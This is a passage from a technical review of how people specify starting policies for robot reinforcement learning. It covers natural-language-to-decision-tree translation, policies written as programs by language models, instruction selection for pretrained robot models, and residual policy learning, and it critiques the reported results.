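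To train their translator, Tambwekar and colleagues needed paragraphs paired with the correct trees. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and assigned them the taxi task or a highway task. In the highway task, a car drives in three-lane traffic, and its state gives the positions and velocities of the four nearest cars.

Each participant saw pictures of the task but did not try it. They dragged checks and actions from a fixed list into an empty tree of two to four levels, then described the finished tree in prose. The trees for each task use only 20 different checks and actions in total.

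The researchers discarded responses whose text left out most of the tree's decisions and made minor corrections to the others. This left 200 descriptions for each task, which is very few for training a neural network, so they created altered copies, each paired with the same tree as the original. Some copies replace words with synonyms. Others come from back-translation, in which a program translates the text into another language and back. For example, "Take the village road if traffic is heavy" might return as "If there is a lot of traffic, use the road through the village". The copies increased the datasets to 978 examples for the taxi and 998 for the highway.

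Asking for the tree first made the data cleaner but also made translation easier. Participants already had a complete policy when they began to write, so their text tends to follow the tree's structure. Someone who writes first might forget to mention long waits or give two contradictory rules. Tambwekar and colleagues acknowledge that the translator may do worse on descriptions collected "in the wild". Everyone in the dataset had also just managed to build a tree, so the data provide little information about the people who would benefit most from writing instead.

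### How the translator works

The translator, HAN2Tree, has an encoder that converts the description into a list of numbers and a decoder that uses these numbers to produce a tree.

The encoder is a hierarchical attention network, which deals with words first and sentences second. It reads each sentence word by word and produces a vector $\mathbf{h}_{it}$ for word $t$ of sentence $i$, which also reflects the words before it. It then combines these vectors into one vector for the sentence:

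$$\mathbf{s}_i = \sum_t \alpha_{it}\,\mathbf{h}_{it}, \qquad \alpha_{it} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{h}_{it}^{\top}\mathbf{w})}{\sum_j \exp(\mathbf{h}_{ij}^{\top}\mathbf{w})}$$

The learned vector $\mathbf{w}$ gives each word a score, and the attention weight $\alpha_{it}$ turns the score into a share of the total. For example, if "traffic" and "heavy" each score 2 in the phrase "if traffic is heavy" and the other two words score 0, then "traffic" and "heavy" get weights of 0.44 each and the others get 0.06 each. The encoder then weights sentences in the same way to produce a single vector for the whole description, so a sentence about the weather can have little influence on the result.

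The decoder starts at the top of the tree and predicts one token at a time, each a single check or action. After a check, it continues separately along a yes branch and a no branch. It stops when every branch has ended or the tree has reached its maximum depth. At each step the decoder calculates new attention weights for the sentences, so it can use one sentence for the heavy-traffic branch and another for the light-traffic branch. The design extends the tree decoder in *Language to Logical Form with Neural Attention* (2016), which turns sentences into formal expressions.

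Training adjusts the network to make the correct tree more probable:

$$p(\text{tree} \mid \text{text}) = \prod_n p(y_n \mid \text{tokens above } n,\ \text{text})$$

Here $y_n$ is the correct token at position $n$. If the network gives probability 0.9 to each correct token in a tree with one check and two actions, the whole tree has probability 0.9³, or 0.73.

The translator handles rare words poorly because, before training, the researchers replaced every word that appeared fewer than five times with a general marker for unknown words. This cut the taxi vocabulary from 1,283 words to 386. If "gridlocked" was one of the words replaced, the translator could not distinguish it from any other unfamiliar word.

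The program then uses a lookup table to get the weights and threshold for each check in the finished tree, and loads them into a differentiable decision tree of the kind Silva and Gombolay used.

### What one wrong token can do

Tambwekar and colleagues measured how often the translated tree matched the participant's tree exactly, and what share of the individual tokens was correct. They compared HAN2Tree with three alternatives. Seq2Seq writes out the tree as a flat sequence. Seq2Tree has the branching decoder but a simpler encoder that does not treat sentences separately. The last model adds word representations from BERT, a language model trained on a large amount of text, to Seq2Tree. The figures are averages from cross-validation, with standard deviations in brackets:

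| Model | Exact trees: taxi | Exact trees: highway | Tokens: taxi | Tokens: highway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAN2Tree | 86.3% (0.6) | 80.4% (0.5) | 95.2% (0.1) | 92.8% (0.4) |
| Seq2Tree | 86.0% (0.6) | 80.1% (0.3) | 94.8% (0.2) | 91.6% (0.2) |
| Seq2Tree with BERT | 81.8% (1.3) | 77.2% (0.7) | 93.1% (0.5) | 90.4% (0.7) |
| Seq2Seq | 76.5% (0.3) | 65.1% (1.0) | 90.4% (0.1) | 88.1% (0.1) |

The branching decoder added about 10 percentage points for the taxi and 15 for the highway. The hierarchical encoder added almost nothing, as HAN2Tree leads Seq2Tree in exact trees by only about 0.3 points, less than one standard deviation. The researchers still prefer HAN2Tree because they expect its encoder to cope better with descriptions of around 1,000 words, though the descriptions in their data average only 81 words for the taxi and 92 for the highway. They suspect that BERT made the results worse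 because there was too little data to adapt it to the task.

Token accuracy can make a translation look better than it is. For the invented instruction "If traffic is heavy, go to the village; otherwise go to the city," the correct tree checks for heavy traffic, with the village under yes and the city under no. If the decoder gets both actions right but checks for light traffic instead, only one token is wrong, but the taxi drives into the city when traffic is heavy, which the user wanted to avoid. The same mistake at the top of a full 15-token tree would leave 93% of the tokens correct but send the taxi down the wrong half of the tree every time.

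Exact matching has the opposite problem, because it counts harmless differences as complete failures. In one error, the translator replaced "Drive to the City" with a branch that checked the waiting time first and then drove to the city. The participant didn't write that, but it is still a sensible policy. A more informative measure would be how often the two trees choose the same action, or how much reward each earns before training.

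The two accuracy figures suggest that errors are concentrated in a minority of trees. If each token had an independent 95.2% chance of being correct, a tree with three checks and four actions would be right 71% of the time, but 86% of all taxi trees were right. One possible reason is that an extra check can cause several errors in the same tree by pushing everything below it out of place. Another is that the translator may already have seen many of the test trees.

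### Were the test descriptions really new?

Tambwekar and colleagues split their data into training and validation sets after adding the altered copies, and they don't mention keeping versions of the same description in the same set. Each original has about four copies on average. If the examples were assigned at random, more than 99% of test descriptions would have at least one other version in the training data, with the same correct tree. The translator could then succeed partly by matching a test description to a paraphrase from its training data.

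Even without copies, two participants may have built the same tree, particularly if it is small. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (2018) examines this problem in systems that translate questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. Many English questions correspond to the same query, so a test can contain new questions whose answers were all in the training data. The paper recommends an additional test in which no query appears in more than one set.

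The researchers could have set aside some of the trees, along with every description of them, before making any copies. They could then have tested the translator on the participants' original text. Without such a test, the 86% and 80% are probably too high for a new user, though it is hard to say by how much.

Even if the reported results are taken at face value, one in five highway descriptions produces a tree that differs from the intended one. It is therefore important that users can correct the tree before training, but this requires them to read a decision tree, which the written description was partly meant to avoid.

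### How much the descriptions helped learning

Tambwekar and colleagues then trained the translated policies with proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. This is a policy-gradient method that discourages large changes in a single update. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) defines its objective, which training tries to increase, as:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\delta,\,1+\delta)\,A\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

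The ratio $\rho$ is the action's new probability divided by its probability before the update. The advantage $A$ estimates how much better the action was than expected, and the clip function keeps $\rho$ between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$. Suppose the taxi had chosen the village with probability 0.5, the trip went better than expected, and $\delta$ is 0.2. The objective improves as the probability rises to 0.6, then stays flat. Clipping makes a sudden loss of the specified behaviour less likely, although many small updates can still add up to a large change.

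The comparison included a standard neural network and a differentiable decision tree with eight leaves and random parameters. As before, the initial reward covers the first 100 runs and the best reward covers the best 100 in a row. Standard errors follow the ± signs:

| Starting policy | Taxi: initial | Taxi: best | Highway: initial | Highway: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.80 ± 0.43 | 8.22 ± 0.04 | −3.79 ± 0.03 | −0.36 ± 0.30 |
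| Random tree | 3.45 ± 0.28 | 8.26 ± 0.12 | −1.49 ± 0.18 | 9.81 ± 0.43 |
| Tree from a description | 4.04 ± 0.32 | 8.79 ± 0.17 | −1.28 ± 0.27 | 10.00 ± 0.41 |

In the highway task, almost all of the advantage over the standard network comes from the tree design. A tree with random parameters reached 9.81, and the descriptions added only 0.19, well within the margin of error. In the taxi task, the descriptions added 0.53 to the best reward, more than the standard errors would explain.

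However, the figures for descriptions come from the best five of 10 to 15 translated trees, and the researchers report no similar selection for random trees. Choosing the best results raises the average even if the trees differ only by luck. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the best five of 10 will average about 0.7 standard deviations above the true mean, and the best five of 15 about 1.0.

If the random-tree results come from five runs, as they did in an earlier version of the experiment, the standard deviation on the highway is about 1, and selection alone could produce a lead of 0.7 to 1.0. The actual lead was much smaller, so a typical translated tree may have ended up no better than a random one, or even worse. For the taxi, selection would explain only 0.2 to 0.3 of the 0.53 lead, so the descriptions may have given a small real benefit. The earlier version was even more selective,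 since it plotted only the best of 15 to 25 trees.

The final paper's wording also varies. Its abstract says that policies from human descriptions "can match" the baselines, while the introduction and conclusion use "outperforms or matches". "Match" is the safer reading for trees, though both kinds of tree clearly outperformed the standard network on the highway. The results also support a more modest hypothesis in the paper, that a differentiable decision tree can still learn when it starts from a novice's description.

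Tambwekar and colleagues attribute the smaller head start on the highway to less accurate translation. Another possible explanation is that people who have only seen pictures of a highway may write worse policies for it. The researchers had the participants' original trees and could have trained those too to tell the two explanations apart. If the original trees started with much higher performance than the translated ones, translation would be the problem.

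Neither task requires much from the description. The taxi's state has three parts, and the fixed list already contains every check and action the translator can use. If a user writes "avoid the city after a football match", the translator has to omit the instruction or replace it with something on the list. A new task therefore needs a new list and probably a few hundred new descriptions. A small physical robot running a taxi policy did take its passenger to the airport, but this was a single demonstration on a testbed and doesn't show how well the method works on hardware.

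### From policies to strategies

Tambwekar later studied broader descriptions using the board game Risk, in which players fight over territories. Participants placed their troops on a map, rated six goals such as "maximize battles" from −100 to 100, and chose up to eight constraints. They then described their strategy in prose. The dataset contains 1,053 examples from 230 people. Tambwekar fine-tuned a language model called RoBERTa on these data, and it learned to recover the goals and constraints from the text and the troop placements.

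In this project, Tambwekar gave people and ChatGPT the same task as the specialised model on 30 held-out examples, a test that the decision-tree work lacked. The specialised model did significantly better than both. The ChatGPT of the time is a weak benchmark now, but the human comparison is still useful because it indicates how ambiguous the descriptions are. The translator's 86% on the taxi trees would be excellent if careful readers could reconstruct only 80% of them, but would leave a lot of room to improve if readers could reconstruct nearly all of them.

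The Risk model outputs goals and constraints, which do not specify what a player should do in each situation, so a planner or learning algorithm is needed to turn them into behaviour. Zhu (2026) returns to describing the policy itself, but uses large language models to generate the policy's structure from instructions and learns its numerical parameters from demonstrations.

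## Policies written as programs by language models

Tambwekar and colleagues needed 200 descriptions to train a translator for each task, and the translator could only choose from a fixed list of checks and actions. A general-purpose language model can write a policy as a short program without any training examples for the task, and it can write new state checks when a description needs them. If a taxi owner writes "avoid the city after a football match", the model can add a check that compares the time with a list of fixtures, provided the taxi's computer has such a list.

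The model also fills gaps in the description with its own guesses. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cola can. The model's first program searched the camera image for something silver, but the simulator draws the can in red, so the arm never found it.

A model's guesses can also differ from one attempt to the next, even when each is a sensible reading of the same request. In *HuGo*, Choi, Ye and colleagues (2026) asked a model for many separate programs that would make a humanoid robot push a box to a target. Some programs pushed the box straight towards the target. Others lined the robot up with one face of the box and switched faces whenever the box drifted, and these programs rarely finished in time.

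When a language model writes the policy, the distinction between a goal and a policy specification becomes less clear. Someone who writes only "unlock the door" has stated a goal, but the robot still starts with a rule for every situation because the model has supplied the rules. The person may not know what those rules are without reading the program or watching the robot.

### From a description to an RLang program

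RLang, which Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a programming language for giving a reinforcement learning program partial knowledge of its task. A computer can run RLang statements directly, so no translator has to be trained to interpret them.

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) use two kinds of RLang statement. A Feature is a state check or a measurement, and a Policy chooses an action based on the features. They give the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 the grammar of RLang, annotated example programs and a description of the task. The description covers the objective, what the robot can observe and which actions it can take, and it may include a strategy in ordinary language. The model then writes both the features and the policy.

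In one task, a simulated robot in a grid world has to find a key and unlock a door. It sees only a patch of seven by seven squares. One of the features that the model wrote inspects the square directly ahead and returns 1 if it contains a key. Another scans the whole patch for a key. The policy tries its rules from top to bottom and uses the first one that applies. These are some of its lines, with new comments:

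```
Feature key_fwd := key_ahead

if door_locked_ahead == 1.0:   # locked door in front
    Execute toggle             # try to open it
elif key_fwd == 1.0:           # key in front
    Execute pickup
elif key_vis == 1.0:           # key somewhere in view
    ...                        # turn or step towards it
elif door_vis == 1.0:          # door somewhere in view
    ...                        # turn or step towards it
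elif wall_fwd == 1.0:          # otherwise follow the walls
    Execute turn_right
```

Anyone who knows a little programming can read this policy and check it for mistakes. It may have one, because none of the published rules checks whether the robot is carrying the key. If the robot sees the door before the key, it will walk up to the door and try to open it. The door stays locked and the view doesn't change, so the same rule applies again and the robot keeps trying until time runs out. Kadkol and Wong condensed the program for publication, so the full version may include the missing check.

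Programs with fixed rules and no memory can get stuck, because they always respond to the same view with the same action. If those actions bring the robot back to an earlier situation, it will repeat them. Kadkol and Wong observed this in a harder task, where the robot also has to fetch a box from the next room. Some programs made the robot follow a closed path through the room, and others made it oscillate between the same few actions. A differentiable decision tree would probably escape eventually, because it chooses its actions partly at random.

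When a program failed, Kadkol and Wong described the failure to the model in ordinary language and asked for a new version. The simplest task, walking to a goal square in an empty room, needed no re-prompts, while the longest task, in which the robot must first clear an obstacle from the door, needed about six. They give no figure for the unlocking task.

The paper describes the resulting demonstrations as having "effectively no human cost", which is only roughly true, because somebody had to watch each program run and work out what was going wrong. Still, six hints take far less work than 200 descriptions.

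Kadkol and Wong use the finished programs to start and guide reinforcement learning. They had already improved the policies by re-prompting the language model, and other researchers use re-prompting instead of reinforcement learning to improve theirs.

### Rewriting the program instead of training it

An alternative to policy optimisation is to have the language model revise the program repeatedly. After each run on the robot, a person or a model works out what went wrong, and the language model edits the code.

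Reinforcement learning makes many small changes to a policy's parameters, whereas a single rewrite of a program can add a missing step. Rewriting can also make progress when every attempt earns a reward of 0, because the record of a run may show what went wrong, such as the gripper closing two centimetres above the cup. The rewritten policy is still a program that a person can read.

The disadvantage is that a rewrite isn't guaranteed to improve the policy. A gradient at least indicates which small changes should raise the reward, whereas a rewrite depends on the language model correctly identifying what went wrong and how to fix it.

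### ARCHITECT: corrections from a person

*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents ARCHITECT, a system that rewrites a robot's program in response to a person's corrections. The person first gives a robot arm an instruction, such as "place the pasta box upright on the shelf". A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, then inspects the scene and assembles a program from ready-made tools that detect objects, answer questions about a camera image, report the arm's position or move the arm.

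If the robot fails, the person corrects it as they might correct a human helper, for example by saying "grasp the cup a little bit more to the left". The model also receives an execution trace, a record of what happened as the program ran, which helps it find the line of code that the correction concerns.

The model then turns the correction into a skill, a short written guide with example code, and stores it in a library. Before it writes any later program, it reads the entire library. In one correction, a person asked the robot to keep lowering the pasta box until it touched the shelf, and not to finish without letting go. The model wrote a skill called "Guarded Place on Surface", whose main command is:

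```
move_ee_guarded(axis="z", distance=-0.25, force_threshold=5.0)
```

The program lowers the gripper by up to 25 centimetres, stopping if the contact force reaches 5 newtons, then opens the gripper and retreats. The person mentioned neither number and spoke only about a pasta box, but the skill covers any object and any surface. Corrections therefore leave gaps for the model to fill, just as the original descriptions do.

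Chen and colleagues tested ARCHITECT on eight tasks with a real arm. An expert first gave up to five corrections per task, and the researchers then ran the final program ten times. One comparison was Code as Policies, an earlier method in which a language model writes the program once and never revises it. The others included π0 and π0.5, two pretrained robot models that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Such systems are called vision-language-action models. In a further version of ARCHITECT, a model that can interpret images wrote the corrections instead of the expert. The table gives success rates:

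| Task | Code as Policies | π0 | π0.5 | ARCHITECT, automatic corrections | ARCHITECT, human corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana onto plate | 20% | 80% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Block into basket | 40% | 40% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| Baseball into bucket | 60% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Apple and bread into bowl | 10% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 80% |
| Bread out of a cluttered box | 10% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 70% |
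| Close a drawer | 0% | 10% | 0% | 40% | 90% |
| Fold a cloth into a triangle | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70% | 80% |
| Uncover a banana, then move it | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With human corrections, ARCHITECT succeeded in 81% of all runs, compared with 36% for π0.5 and 18% for Code as Policies. It did worse than π0.5 on two simple pick-and-place tasks, the banana and the block. The gap for the banana was one run in ten, and even the gap for the block could be chance.

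The comparison favours ARCHITECT because only it received an expert's help with each task before the test. The version with automatic corrections succeeded in 38% of runs, barely more than π0.5, so most of ARCHITECT's lead seems to come from the expert's advice. Chen and colleagues explain that a person can see at once that the gripper let go too high, or can advise closing it slowly so that the baseball doesn't slip, while a model may struggle to infer either from images.

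Some of the published numbers must also be wrong. For the hidden banana, ARCHITECT has a success rate of 80% but an average progress score of 60%. Every successful run should have a progress score of 100%, so the average cannot be below 80%. This error doesn't change the overall result, since the lead on the harder tasks is large.

### Do the corrections carry over?

Chen and colleagues tested whether a library of saved skills reduces the need to repeat corrections. Six participants each worked on placing a cup upright on a table and a pasta box upright on a shelf. They gave an average of 4.67 corrections per trial when the library was empty and 0.83 when it held the skills from their own earlier session. With those skills available, three of the six gave no corrections.

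Part of that drop could come from practice, since participants may have learned to give better corrections. A second test avoids this problem because the researchers allowed no corrections during the pasta-box task. With no skills, the robot failed for all six participants. With the skills from the cup task, it succeeded for four: all three who had given at least two corrections on the cup, and one of the three who had given a single correction.

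The sample is very small, and the researchers chose the two tasks because they cause similar failures. In both, the robot has to grasp something firmly, lift it clear and lower it gently. Skills for handling a cup may not help with a drawer.

ARCHITECT doesn't need a reward, because a person judges the result and says what should change. For example, a taxi owner who likes quiet roads can repeat or expand on that request whenever the program doesn't follow it. But the person has to keep watching, and improvement stops when they run out of patience or ideas.

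### Rewriting without a person

In HuGo, Choi and colleagues automate the corrections. The language model GPT-5.4 writes a program that sends ten numbers to the robot many times a second. Three control walking and turning, six set the hand positions, and one sets the body height. A separate, fixed policy converts these numbers into joint movements.

The system runs each program from 100 starting positions and measures how often it succeeds. The model then examines one failed run, using measurements and selected video frames, and proposes a small edit. The system keeps the edit only if the success rate rises, a safeguard much like Silva and Gombolay's rollback. Because programs vary so much, Choi and colleagues repeat the whole process ten times and keep the best result, for about 11 dollars per task.

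They compared the programs with a policy that reinforcement learning trained from scratch, using the same ten commands and a reward designed by hand for each task. These are the success rates in simulation with one of the two fixed policies they tried:

| Task | Reinforcement learning | Best program before rewriting | Best program after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duck under low gates | 11% | 100% | 100% |
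| Turn sideways through narrow gates | 0% | 67% | 96% |
| Press a button | 7% | 74% | 80% |
| Push a box to a target | 2% | 49% | 89% |
| Lift a box | 0% | 45% | 76% |

The policy trained by reinforcement learning learned to push the box, but usually pushed it past the target. It did not learn the sequence of approaching, lining up, acting and then holding still that the programs spell out. However, the fixed policy that moves the joints in these tests was also trained by reinforcement learning. HuGo shows that programs can replace reinforcement learning for high-level decisions if the robot can already walk and reach.

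The rewriting also worked on a physical robot. One program for pressing a button succeeded 90% of the time in simulation but only 20% on the real robot, because the hand stopped a few centimetres short. The model identified this error from the real runs and changed the program to make the hand aim further in. After three accepted edits, the program reached 90% on the real robot, though each version had only ten trials.

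A person's knowledge can still help a great deal. When the humanoid used a less accurate fixed policy, its arms knocked the box off its stand before they could lift it. The model could observe the box falling but never identified the arms' approach as the cause. A short hint from a person about the geometry raised the success rate from 25% to 72%.

Kumar found a similar limit when a coding agent, Claude Code, rewrote an entire simulated controller, including the code that interprets the camera image. The agent solved the cola-can task in two rewrites, after changing the colour to red and excluding a small red marker on the bin. Stacking one cube on another took 20 versions. In early versions, the agent kept adjusting the movements, until it traced errors of 5 to 8 centimetres to a wrong sign in a camera formula. The final version succeeded 91% of the time. In the remaining cases, the gripper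 bumped the lower cube, which the agent correctly identified as the cause but never found a way to avoid.

Success also depends on the agent. Kumar gave the same three tasks to OpenAI's Codex, running GPT 5.3, and it solved none of them within the same number of attempts.

### Rewriting while the robot acts

All these systems finish a program before the robot starts an attempt. The agent in *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead writes code during the attempt. It looks through the cameras, writes some code, moves the arm, checks the outcome and writes more code. With GPT-6 Astra, it succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight task set-ups on real robots, including assembling parts, flipping dice and throwing an object at a target.

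Jia and colleagues compared an agent that keeps rewriting its program with ASPIRE, which refines a program in simulation and on the robot and then freezes it. In a task of building a block pyramid, ASPIRE's program succeeded in all 25 simulated trials but only one of ten real ones. The agent that kept rewriting its program succeeded in all ten real trials.

HuGo's best button-pressing program, by contrast, succeeded in 93% of real trials without changes. One likely reason is that HuGo's robot got object positions from a motion-capture system, whereas ASPIRE's program had to estimate them from camera images. A fixed program may be good enough when the measurements are reliable.

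Continuous rewriting is slow and expensive. Assembling four pairs of parts took an average of 37 minutes and cost almost 17 dollars per success. A faster version that groups several actions together reduced this to about 8 minutes and 4 dollars. The person specifies the task but cannot inspect a finished policy beforehand, because the agent writes much of it after the robot has started to move, deciding how to carry out the task as it goes.

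### When is reinforcement learning still needed?

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, compared rewriting with reinforcement learning more broadly. Their method, PromptPO, gave Gemini 3 Pro the code for a task's reward and descriptions of its states and actions. In each round, the model wrote ten candidate policies, the system tested them all, and the model reviewed the best one before writing more.

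PromptPO matched or beat the best reinforcement learning method in 15 of 19 simulated environments, and in 11 of them it needed less than a tenth as much practice. Two of the 15 were grid worlds that neither method solved, so the total slightly overstates PromptPO's success.

PromptPO's four losses were all in MuJoCo, a set of tasks in which the policy directly controls the turning force at each joint. Three of these tasks involved walking or hopping robots, and the fourth was balancing a pole. PromptPO did much better at moving a robot arm when each action specified how far the hand should move.

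The programs it wrote help to explain the difference. For every robotics task, the model wrote a proportional controller, which makes each command proportional to the remaining error:

$$u = K\,(x_{\text{goal}} - x)$$

Here $x$ is the current position and $K$ is a number that the model can tune. If the hand is 10 centimetres from a button and $K$ is 0.5, the first command moves it 5 centimetres and the next moves it 2.5. This method suits a hand that has to reach a point, but a running robot has no single position to reach, and the right force at each joint depends on what all the other joints are doing. A programmer would struggle to write down such relationships, but reinforcement learning can capture them by adjusting thousands of weights.

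The comparison is also uneven, as the researchers acknowledge. The language model starts with knowledge from its training data, while reinforcement learning starts with none. In one case, the model reproduced a maze layout from public documentation, so the researchers switched to a new maze.

The two unsolved grid worlds gave their main reward only if the robot visited two special squares in the right order before reaching the goal. Neither method discovered this rule. When the researchers briefly explained it in ordinary language, PromptPO produced a policy that followed it.

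These experiments don show whether rewriting or reinforcement learning is the better way to improve a policy that a person has already specified. Choi and colleagues and Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill both start reinforcement learning from random parameters, whereas their language models have extensive pretraining. A fairer test would improve one copy of the same initial program by rewriting and another by reinforcement learning. For now, the evidence favours rewriting when a task consists of recognisable steps, and reinforcement learning when success depends on fine control of forces.

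### Structure from language, numbers from demonstrations

*Structured Policies for Efficient Knowledge-Guided Learning from Humans* (Zhu, 2026) combines instructions with demonstrations. For example, a person might say, "Slow down before a sharp bend." A language model would write a structure that links the shape of the road to the car's speed, and recordings of good driving would determine what counts as a sharp bend and how slowly the car should take it.

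This division suits what people find easy to express. Most drivers know to brake before a bend, but few could give the right speed in metres per second. Zhu reports that the method learns from fewer demonstrations and copes better with unfamiliar situations in simulated car racing and lunar landing. A second version lets users add instructions and demonstrations as they go, and Zhu tested it with people without a technical background. Both versions learn by imitation, so reinforcement learning would be a further step.

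### Instructions to pretrained robot models

A vision-language-action model such as π0.5 already contains a policy. An instruction $\ell$ selects part of it, so the probability of an action becomes $\pi(a \mid s, \ell)$ instead of $\pi(a \mid s)$. A person can therefore also specify a starting policy by giving an instruction, without writing rules or code.

The specification can be unreliable because the person cannot see which behaviour the words will select. Chen and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded with "Put the red apple in the pan" but failed with "Onto the pan, place the apple". ARCHITECT succeeded with both but failed with a long-winded version on which π0.5 succeeded.

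*Adapting Generalist Robot Policies with Semantic Reinforcement Learning* (Bhatia, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to find instructions that work. Its method, SARL, leaves the robot model unchanged and treats each instruction as an action. A vision-language model generates candidate instructions, and SARL learns a value $Q(s,\ell)$ for each one, much as Maclin and Shavlik's player learned a value for each move. SARL then uses a softmax to choose higher-valued instructions more often.

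In one real task, the robot had to put a hammer on a plate, but it tended to pick up a spoon when an instruction mentioned the hammer. Instructions about movement, such as "move down and grasp", worked better.

SARL raised the success rate from near 0% to as much as 80% after 60 to 100 attempts. Learned corrections to the robot's movements, a form of residual policy, made no progress on several of the same tasks. Such corrections work best when the robot is already doing nearly the right thing, and can't easily turn reaching for a spoon into reaching for a hammer. SARL, however, can only combine behaviours the robot model already has. On a simulated set of ten long tasks, it made substantial progress on five and left four unsolved.

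For the real tasks, Bhatia and colleagues also started SARL with three successful demonstrations, which an operator produced by giving the robot model one instruction after another. This is close to policy specification in the original sense, because a person chooses an instruction for each situation and reinforcement learning improves on those choices.

In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim for a robot that eventually works without step-by-step instructions. They noticed that pretrained robot models often stall halfway through a long task, even though they can perform each step separately. A vision-language model acts as a coach, watching the robot and picking the next unfinished step, such as "Turn on the front right burner of the stove," from a list prepared for the task.

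Naming the right step for a stalled robot made it 4.6 times as likely to complete that step, but the rate rose only from about 3% to 13%. Tao and colleagues relabelled each successful run with the instruction for the whole task, then trained the robot model on these runs using supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning.

Across 18 simulated tasks, the robot's success rate without a coach rose from 47.4% to 59.3% when the coach in the training runs read the simulator's exact state, and to 56.8% when the coach saw only camera images. Training on the robot's own uncoached successes gave a success rate of 51.9%.

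Keeping the image-based coach during the test, with no further training, reduced success to 41.9%. The coach rescued some attempts but disrupted others that would have succeeded. Training avoided this disruption by using only attempts in which the coach's instructions had led to success.

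## Using a specification without building it into the network

A program written by a language model may contain loops, memory or a call to a route planner, none of which fits into a decision tree with smooth tests. Many hand-written controllers have the same problem. Gradient-based training cannot adjust such a program, but it can train a separate network with the program's help. The network can learn to correct the program's actions, or to copy them and then improve on them. The program can also guide the network's exploration or determine extra rewards.

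### Learning a correction

In a residual policy, a network $f_\theta$ supplies the correction to the person's fixed controller:

$$a = \pi_{\text{spec}}(s) + f_\theta(s)$$

Suppose a controller pushes a plug towards a socket, but a badly calibrated camera makes it aim 1 millimetre too far to the right. A network could correct this by outputting "1 millimetre left" in every state, without learning how to reach the socket. If the error changed direction between attempts, the network would also need an input that reveals the direction, such as the contact force.

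Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Residual Policy Learning* that the controller can be any program, because training requires the derivative of the action with respect to $\theta$, and only $f_\theta$ depends on $\theta$. For the learning algorithm, the controller is part of the environment, and the arm moves as the controller commands when the network outputs zero.

Silver and colleagues set the last layer of the network to zero, so that the correction starts at zero. They then trained the critic alone for a while, because the network learns by moving towards actions with high predicted rewards, and an untrained critic's predictions are meaningless.

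They tested the method on simulated robot arms, with controllers that were each flawed in a different way. The only reward in these tasks was for getting the object to its target:

| Task | Flaw in the controller | Controller alone | With a learned correction | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a cube | Considers only a few coarse moves | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a slippery cube | Expects five times as much friction | 45% | 100% | 100% |
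| Pick up and place a cube | Overshoots and oscillates | 50% | 100% | 100%, with about ten times the practice |
| Drag a cube with a hook, using noisy sensors | Expects exact positions | 15% | 80% | Almost never succeeds |
| Drag odd objects over bumps with a hook | Expects a cube on a flat table | 55% | Just under 80% | Almost never succeeds |

The corrections helped most in the two hook tasks, where the robot must pick up a tool before it can earn any reward. A robot learning from scratch never touched the hook when the table had bumps. The controller was designed to use the hook, though it often dropped it when the sensors were noisy.

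Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) developed the same idea independently in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* and tried it on a real arm. The robot had to insert a block between two standing blocks without tipping them over. When the standing blocks were straight, the hand-made controller succeeded in all 20 trials, both with and without a learned correction. When the researchers rotated the standing blocks by up to 20 degrees, the controller alone succeeded in 2 of 20 trials and the corrected version in 15. The network had learned to nudge the blocks into place after about three hours of practice.

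This division of labour suits written specifications because an engineer can easily describe how to move the gripper to a known position, but would struggle to write down how hard to nudge a loose block. The experiment's main limitation was the camera system, which Johannink and colleagues had to build carefully to measure the blocks' positions and angles.

The correction can also use raw images. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019) gave the network small greyscale pictures and rewarded it for making the current picture resemble one of a finished insertion. On the hardest of three connectors, a simple controller succeeded in 52% of attempts, the corrected controller in 100%, and learning from scratch in none. Without the controller, the robot sometimes exploited the reward by lowering the plug in front of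 or behind the socket, which looked about right in the camera image. The controller prevented this by keeping the plug centred.

### When corrections do harm

Adding a learned correction can make a good controller perform worse. Schoettler and colleagues also trained corrections with a different reinforcement learning algorithm, TD3. On the USB connector, the controller alone succeeded every time, but with a correction TD3 had learned from images, the robot never succeeded. TD3 tended to push its outputs to the edge of the permitted range, which may be part of the reason.

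Random exploration is especially damaging in precise tasks. If a peg has 3 millimetres of clearance and the network adds random movements of a centimetre, the robot will miss the hole and earn no reward, even if the controller would have succeeded. Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Decorator*, therefore limit both the size of the correction and how often the robot uses it:

$$a = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{base}}(s) + f_\theta(s) & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \\ \pi_{\text{base}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad -\alpha < f_\theta(s) < \alpha$$

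The probability $\varepsilon$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training. In the early attempts the robot mostly follows the original policy, so it continues to earn rewards while the network learns.

Yuan and colleagues started from policies that large networks had learned from demonstrations, but their method treats the starting policy as a black box, so it would work the same way with a written program. It reached near-perfect success on all the simulated tasks they tried, including the peg task. Corrections without these limits improved performance on only three of six tasks with one type of starting policy, and did poorly with the other.

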